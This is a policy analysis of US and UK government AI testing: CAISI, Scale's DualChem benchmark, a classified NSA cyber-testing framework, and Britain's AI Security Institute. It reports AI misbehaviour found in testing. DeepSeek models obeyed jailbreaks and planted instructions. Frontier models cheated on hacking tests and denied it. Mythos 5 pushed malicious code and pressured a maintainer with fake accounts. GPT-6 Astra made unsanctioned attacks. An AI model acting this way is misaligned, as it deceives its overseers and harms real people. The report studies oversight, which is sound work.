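The center's strongest published criticism is of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task. The center published an evaluation of another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026.

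The center needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models, since anyone can download them. The gap in the jailbreak test is too large to be an artifact of the method, and a business choosing a model would want to know about it. But the DeepSeek reports are weak evidence of the center's independence, because the administration wants American companies to beat Chinese ones and welcomes a report that a Chinese model is unsafe. An equally blunt report on an American company that had just given the center access to its unreleased model would be better evidence. The center's 2024 reports are the closest it has come to this in public.

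### Scale AI and DualChem

The center also works with an outside evaluator, Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data and testing services. Their partnership, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), began in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale had the staff to write many good tests, and the government had expertise about the risks. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

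Scale released the result, DualChem, on October 28, 2026. It is a benchmark of 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic, and their purpose is ambiguous because the same process could make a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

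Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' ratings of how sensitive a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful purpose. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

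This suggests that the models' safeguards respond more to a request's wording than to its likely use. It doesn't show how much a model would help a real novice. Scale's research lead described the project as partly about that kind of uplift, but only a human uplift study can measure it. A correct answer to an ambiguous question may also be what an honest chemist needs.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. That makes the scores more reliable, but outsiders have to trust Scale and the center about the quality of the questions. Scale also sells services to AI companies, and Meta, which competes with all five of the developers, bought a 49% stake in it in June 2025. These ties don't mean that Scale biased the benchmark, but a government center that uses an outside tester should explain how it deals with them.

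DualChem also came out months after the center had stopped publishing its own reports, so the public learned about a government testing project from the private partner. The partner was in effect freer to speak than the agency.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, but that the government should interpret the results and make the decisions. This division of labor is sensible if the government has enough experts to check Scale's work.

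### Whether a test helps a developer in court

If CAISI tests a model before its release and someone later uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer could probably cite the test in court as evidence, but the test would not be a complete defense.

In most American states, a company can show a jury that its product met an official safety standard as evidence that the company was careful, but the jury can still find the product defective. CAISI's testing gives a developer less to show a jury, because CAISI sets no standard for a model to meet and issues no approval.

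Federal approval sometimes blocks lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally could not bring state-law claims over the design of a medical device that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket review. But in 1996 it had allowed such claims against a device that had passed only a lighter check, because the agency had not imposed specific safety requirements on it. A voluntary test under an MOU is further from full review than that lighter check was. The defense that protects military contractors wouldn't apply either, because it covers equipment built to the government's detailed specifications, and the government didn't design Claude or GPT.

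The test could even hurt the developer. If the center had reported a weakness and the company had released the model without fixing it, the hospital's lawyers would want the report because it would prove that the company knew about the weakness. If the report were classified, both sides might be unable to use it.

An agreement between NIST and a company can't limit the company's liability to outsiders, but Congress could. A 2002 law lets the Department of Homeland Security review anti-terrorism products and limits the liability of companies whose products qualify. A similar law for AI would give developers a strong reason both to submit to testing and to lobby for easy tests.

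Cooperation also doesn't protect a developer from government restrictions. Anthropic had been giving the center access to its models for almost two years when the government, citing national security, imposed export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, speaking in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the order the first known case of the government telling the leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public and had to be shut off.

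### Money, access and directors

A developer that disliked one of the center's reports could legally send its next model late or not at all. There is no public evidence that any of the five has done this, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to strengthen the center and increase its funding. A developer benefits from a competent federal tester, which finds bugs for free and may make stricter laws seem less necessary. But companies may support the center because it is useful to them, so their support is weak evidence of how they would act if it became a nuisance.

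The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That has to pay for computing and for scientists who could earn several times as much at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give it a basis in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported. A tester with little money has to choose which models to skip and how deeply to examine the others, and it relies more on developers for help, though it isn't necessarily biased.

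The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him, announced the three new agreements in May, and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Burns's short tenure gives later directors a reason to be cautious about findings the White House wouldn't like.

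### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials worried that people might use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was to last while the administration carried out an executive order the president had signed a week earlier. Among other things, the order gave the NSA a leading part in classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The center would keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* gives a fuller account.

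Some officials thought the executive order directed a new group to do work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the pause and told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort."

This report relies on the Journal's anonymous sources for the order's exact wording and scope, because the order isn't public. The halt in publishing the center's research is better established. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported it as fact in November, five months into the "pause."

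The first known objection from Congress came on June 26, when Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA should help secure AI, and argued that it could do so alongside the center. He praised the center's reports on DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe models, and asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible." Budd raised the matter two months earlier than the Associated Press account suggests, which says lawmakers began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

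On August 19 the Commerce Department also issued a new scientific integrity policy without the old commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in September. It also omitted independent review of scientific work. In October Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Lutnick demanding an explanation and listed NIST among the bodies whose credibility was at risk. Both letters are mainly about census and economic statistics, and neither claims that anyone has altered an AI test. But the policy covers the whole department, so a CAISI scientist whose superiors suppressed a result would have weaker grounds to object than before.

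### Reporting to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the center about six months earlier, so the White House's influence on it was already growing before the publication halt. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals.

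If both accounts are right, Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop the center's publications, now also oversees some of its senior staff. This is worse because the oversight is reportedly informal. A formal transfer would leave a record of who may give the center orders, and Congress could ask that person to testify. Under an informal arrangement, the Commerce Department remains responsible on paper for decisions it may not be making.

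The White House has a case, however. One of its officials told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. The Associated Press reports that others think being nearer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though critical of how the administration has treated the center, unintentionally lends this view some support. It describes the center as having some of the best technical staff in Washington, and points out that nobody in the government or the companies has any legal duty to listen to them. In June the government took two of the most advanced models off the market, and anyone making a decision like that should hear directly from the people who test models.

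Critics mainly fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings to please the tech industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but there are incentives to do it. The White House wants American AI to lead the world, and a report that an American model is dangerous would embarrass it and could move markets. The benefits of working closely with the White House also don't require White House control, since scientists can brief the president's advisers daily and still decide for themselves what to publish.

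There are also reasonable arguments for secrecy. Attackers can use a published report to find the most useful model, and foreign governments can use it to learn how far American companies have got. Developers may also share more if they don't expect their failures to be made public. Probably the best argument for stopping all publication at once is that withholding only the alarming reports can still alert attackers. If the center publishes most of its results, attackers can infer from its silence about a particular model that the results were alarming.

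But the center could avoid that problem by leaving out the scores and publishing, for each model, how many days it had for testing, whether the safeguards were on, which subjects it covered and whether the developer fixed what it found. That information wouldn't help an attacker much, and it would show the public how thorough each test was. The 2024 reports disclosed more than this without giving instructions for causing harm. Officials may have good reasons for thinking that today's models are too dangerous for such reports, but they haven't explained why the DeepSeek evaluations had to stop too, when anyone with enough computers can download those models and repeat the tests.

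Obernolte's bill would make the center harder to abolish, and a larger budget would let it test more models, but neither would restart publication by itself. To do that, Congress would have to specify in law what the center must publish and who, if anyone, may block publication.

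## The classified testing framework of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and officials paused public reports from the Commerce Department's AI testing center while they carried out the order. Section 3 gives the government a second way to examine models before release. The center, a civilian office, tests for several kinds of danger under its own agreements with developers. The new arrangement is voluntary for companies and covers only models' hacking ability. It gives the deciding role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Officials finished the detailed terms in August 2026 but have kept them secret.

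### What section 3 provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the system. NIST, which houses the testing center, has only a consulting role.

The agencies first had to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Keeping the test secret makes sense because the best questions would draw on what the NSA knows about breaking into networks, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, a company may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and the public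 can't comment on the criteria as it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

A model that reaches a certain threshold on the benchmark is a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, the order leaves open who applies the threshold to a particular model. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, written for the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, assumes that the director will do this too, and other analysts read the order the same way.

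The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government together choose these organizations, which get the model before the public does, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

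An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense (2026), his adviser David Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. However, a company avoids a delay only if it would have held the finished model for a month anyway. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how much longer the public may have to wait.

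It is also unclear when the 30 days begin. The NSA can't measure a model's hacking ability without using the model, but the order provides for access only to models that are already covered. Some testing must therefore happen before the 30 days or use up part of them.

Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements," but the framework has to supply the terms. The limits on use may matter most, because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its job and would have its own uses for a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. The terms could require the agency to delete the model after the test or allow it to keep it. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

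Nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

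### What the order leaves out

The order doesn't mention liability. In August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). If this happened while the government was testing a model, the victim would have to rely on ordinary law, including the Federal Tort Claims Act, which has an exception for policy judgments. So would patients whose hospital received a model early as a trusted partner and lost their records because of it.

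If a government employee leaked an unreleased model, the developer couldn't sue on the basis of the order because, under section 5, the order gives no one an enforceable right against the United States. To sue, the developer would need a contract with the government or a claim under some other law.

The order doesn't require anyone to publish anything, including how many models the agencies tested, which ones were covered or whether the developers fixed any problems found.

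The framework also has no procedure for a bad result. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the testers and the developer disagree about a fix. Under the framework's written terms, the developer can still release the model.

The benchmark's focus on hacking is another limit. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, and the government would have to learn of the danger through the Commerce Department's center or some other channel. The order also provides no new funding. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, one of the three agencies responsible, had already lost a third of its staff.

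### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the final text with invited companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the tech industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that may know the details.

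The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios raised this point, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, the framework applies to closed models, meaning those whose developers don't let others download them. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either. The actual criteria may be more precise than reported, since the threshold is classified and the people who were briefed may not have seen it, but the reported criteria still give little help to a company planning a release.

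Under the security terms, the government would limit which employees can use a model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who opens it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing at that stage makes the results more accurate, because late training can change what a model can do, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

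The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Developers cannot recall an open model once they have posted it, because anyone can copy it, so testing before release matters even more than for a closed model. The administration may have had practical reasons. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that a voluntary American framework was never going to be the right tool for them. But American companies release open models too. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that officials were considering whether to include open models.

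The final text also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September 9. An OpenAI agent had recently hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. European Union law requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Axios also reported that officials had not let the companies scan or photograph the framework, so even those that had seen it were essentially relying on memory.

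Companies that weren't invited are worse off. Some may not volunteer because they know too little about the review, Semafor reported. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wants the text published. Five Democratic senators asked for details in a letter described by Fortune (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected to a "black-boxed" evaluation whose criteria and reasoning the public can't see.

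The White House has still not released the framework. Axios reported in August that the White House did not plan to make the text public (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In early September, Hale (2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and Conner (2026) reported the same in mid-October (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

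The list of participants is not public either. An NSA deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Neither the government nor any developer appears to have confirmed that a particular model has gone through the review. GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious candidate, since OpenAI had released it by early September and put it in the company's highest cyber risk category.

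### How voluntary it is

The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out of the framework, but Levi and colleagues expect that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

The administration soon used much stronger pressure. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but they led Anthropic to disable both. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently told the department about a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The classified benchmark was not yet ready, so Anthropic's models can't have failed it.

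Two weeks later, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the June 26 release to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman called this "bad news." The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but objected to making such government vetting of early users permanent. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8.

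Critics on the left and right concluded that the US now effectively had a licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the export controls as an implicit threat to every later model. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

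Both episodes came before the framework was finished, so they don't show how it works. Anthropic received a legal order, whereas OpenAI received a request, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a developer deciding in August whether to volunteer had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, using a power that section 3 does not limit, so refusing would have been a serious commercial risk.

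Anthropic's case also raises the question of whether the government treats companies equally. In February, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was unconstitutional. The administration's allies deny that this dispute influenced the export controls. Published criteria would make that denial easier to check.

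The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a more favorable view of the order, arguing that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This seems right, and such a benchmark would be useful under any later law, but someone outside the NSA would still need to check that it works.

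On September 29 the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, covering the companies' own controls. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord.

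This accord is less demanding of companies than a government test. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without finding out how well its model can hack, and a board committee answers to shareholders. But Trump posted the text on social media the same day, so the public can at least compare the companies' conduct with their promises. The accord also leaves open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

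### A proposal for outside assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists criticized the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, no qualified outsider would be able to notice. For example, a test that overlooked a common method of attack would pass dangerous models, and the NSA would not see the problem in the scores.

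The federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs, the research centers that contractors run for federal agencies, as third-party assessors. It suggested MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorize it.

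The proposal's strongest point is security clearance, because these centers already have secure facilities and technical staff used to defense work, while most private AI evaluators would need months or years to get the same access. The centers also don't depend on AI developers for money. The harder problem may be finding enough people who understand both classified cyber operations and frontier models, since the NSA, the Commerce Department's testers and the AI companies all want to hire them.

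The federation considers the cost manageable because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts. With those contracts in place, the government doesn't need to create a new organization, but they don't cover the extra staff and computing. Without new money, the centers would have to take people off other defense work.

Any delay would depend on what the assessors do. If they tested every model and the NSA then repeated the work, 30 days would be very tight, because the British institute's deepest early tests took several weeks. They could instead examine the benchmark between releases, to look for missing kinds of attack and check whether the scores predict what models can do on realistic networks. This would not delay any launches, and it would address the federation's main worry about undetected errors. The assessors could also retest a few models each year to check whether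 the NSA had applied its standard correctly.

The assessors' independence is the weakest part of the plan. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centers, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. The federation presents the centers' working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. They do help the centers get access, but a center whose budget depends on the department has a reason to assess it leniently.

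The assessors may still catch mistakes that NSA staff miss, because they are scientists with a different employer and their own professional reputations. A written disagreement is also harder to ignore than a doubt raised in a meeting. Congress could strengthen this check by requiring the assessors to send their reports to the congressional intelligence committees as well as to the NSA, and by excluding any center that the NSA sponsors.

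The federation also proposes that NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. This is cheaper and easier to support than its other proposal. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month before its competitors can fix its systems first. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules, the administration could give one political party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other.

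Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about how the benchmark works, but writing them well is difficult. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Many of these organizations couldn't meet strict rules for protecting an unreleased model, so criteria based mainly on security would favor big companies that already have good defenses. NIST could let small organizations benefit through a qualified contractor that runs the model for them. Officials could still apply published criteria unfairly, but a rejected applicant could at least cite them when objecting.

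## Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models with its own staff and has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. It works with the intelligence agencies, yet it has kept publishing unflattering results about named American models. It depends on American companies for early access to their models, and a White House request interrupted that access in September 2026.

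### A government office without legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in November 2023. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department. The institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute has no statute of its own, so the move needed no new law, and a prime minister could also shrink or close it without one.

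The institute can't compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it relies on companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers and wants to contribute its expertise to shared standards. Companies may share more with a tester that can't fine them, but they can also stop sharing without breaking any law.

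The institute spends roughly $80 million a year, judging by the ABC News comparison with CAISI's budget. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute pays less than AI companies do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government.

### What the companies have agreed to

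The government has signed memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they promise less about testing than one might expect.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* has a section on exchanging technical information. Under this section, the two sides will work together to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" a new information-sharing program with the institute. The section doesn't commit OpenAI to supplying any particular model, and the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

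Google DeepMind made two agreements in December 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers the government's plan for economic growth through AI and the country's preparations for much more powerful systems. The second agreement is a research memorandum with the institute itself, under which Google DeepMind (2025) promised access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, along with joint reports and publications. The research includes ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes this research as an addition to two years of model testing, so the testing must be covered by some other arrangement.

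Anthropic's memorandum dates from February 2025 and is mainly about using its Claude models in public services, according to IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*.

DSIT also says that the institute has "access agreements" with the major developers. These probably matter most for testing, but the government has apparently not published them. The OpenAI memorandum allows separate binding agreements, so OpenAI and the institute could have an unpublished confidentiality contract. Outsiders therefore don't know how long before a launch the institute is supposed to get a model, or what happens if it arrives late.

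Under British law, unlike American law, the government owns the copyright in tests that its employees write. The institute gives away some of its tools, including Inspect, its evaluation software, which several other national institutes use. Britain's Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for trade secrets, national security and information that a company supplied in confidence, so a developer has reasonable protection against disclosure even without a special contract.

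### What it publishes

The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests. Greenberg wrote for the news site DIGIT that the report found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy in controlled experiments, but no harmful or spontaneous behavior. About seven months later, that finding was no longer reassuring.

The AI Security Institute reported on its blog in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. In July it reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long a company can keep a dangerous ability under its control before anyone can download something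 similar.

The institute also evaluates specific models. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at multi-step simulated attacks. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. The institute later gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a harder test, on a simulated network with no planted way in.

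In July the institute examined whether models cheat in such tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating is a problem for developers, and it also distorts the institute's own scores, because a model that uses a forbidden shortcut looks more skilled than it is. Testers can't correct the score if they don't notice the cheating.

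The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a mistake in the institute's own testing. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. According to the report, published a week later, staff had given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what a real attacker could do with them. In 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge, or about 8%, an agent took action against real people or organizations. That figure combines several models, so it isn't a rate for any one of them.

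The worst case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. If someone had suffered a loss, the Crown Proceedings Act of 1947 would have let them sue the government for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer. The institute published the report even though its admission that staff gave the agents internet access would have helped such a lawsuit.

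In October six of its researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the attack happened. They rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran the model in it again and read its reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that the targets were fake doesn't easily explain those attacks. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis.

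The institute also lost testing time because of the incident. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August and was ready to resume most of its work only at the end of September, after limiting internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes, which the National Cyber Security Centre supported. The institute's first round of tests on GPT-6 Astra took place in early September, during the pause, so it may have left out some of the most informative tests.

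### What it holds back

The institute does not publish separate reports on most of its tests. Up to the end of March 2026, the headlines and summaries on its blog named only five models as having been evaluated, although DSIT counted more than 30 tests over roughly the same period. Some of the other tests appear in research papers or in the companies' announcements.

The institute also publishes more on some subjects than others. Its published evaluations of named models since the start of 2025 are nearly all about hacking or about models disobeying instructions. The blog's recent posts on biology cover methods, such as removing dangerous material from a model's training data, and none includes results on how much a named frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. The institute has probably measured this, since biological and chemical misuse was among its earliest subjects.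 The lack of published results is understandable, but it leaves the public unable to judge these tests.

It isn't clear whether companies see a report before it comes out or can ask for changes. A developer would at least want to check a draft for trade secrets, and in joint publications like those Google DeepMind agreed to, the company's staff help write the text. The institute's publication dates suggest that companies can't easily block a critical report. On September 28, while the White House's request was still in force, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The study of Mythos 5 came out less than two weeks after news that the dispute was over. However, outsiders wouldn't know if a company had persuaded the institute to drop a report.

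### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without first giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. When asked about this, the Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic," but did not explain why the institute had no access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

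The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

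A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out." That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. American agencies may have finished with Astra sooner, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

The British government lobbied to have the request withdrawn. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models, the interruption had lasted more than a month. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but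 he wouldn't promise that this would last, because Britain depends on technology that others own (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

OpenAI has since resumed cooperation with the institute, letting it test GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards off. A British law requiring access would help against a reluctant developer, but it might not have helped in September. An American company can't easily comply if its own government forbids sharing the model, as the American export controls of June 2026 had effectively done.

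### A government that wants AI investment

The institute's government wants AI companies to invest in Britain and sell to its public services. The memoranda combine the two interests, often in a single document. A minister negotiating with OpenAI about data centers might not welcome a harsh report on the company's latest model. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office brought it closer to this conflict, because the same department now leads on AI strategy and on getting civil servants to use AI.

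Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she left these full-time jobs, Narayan praised her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has set aside for data centers. She remains the institute's vice-chair and advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both jobs gave her and her fellow testers a direct route to the prime minister, which CAISSI's supporters would like to have. It also gave a senior tester a professional stake in good relations with the industry.

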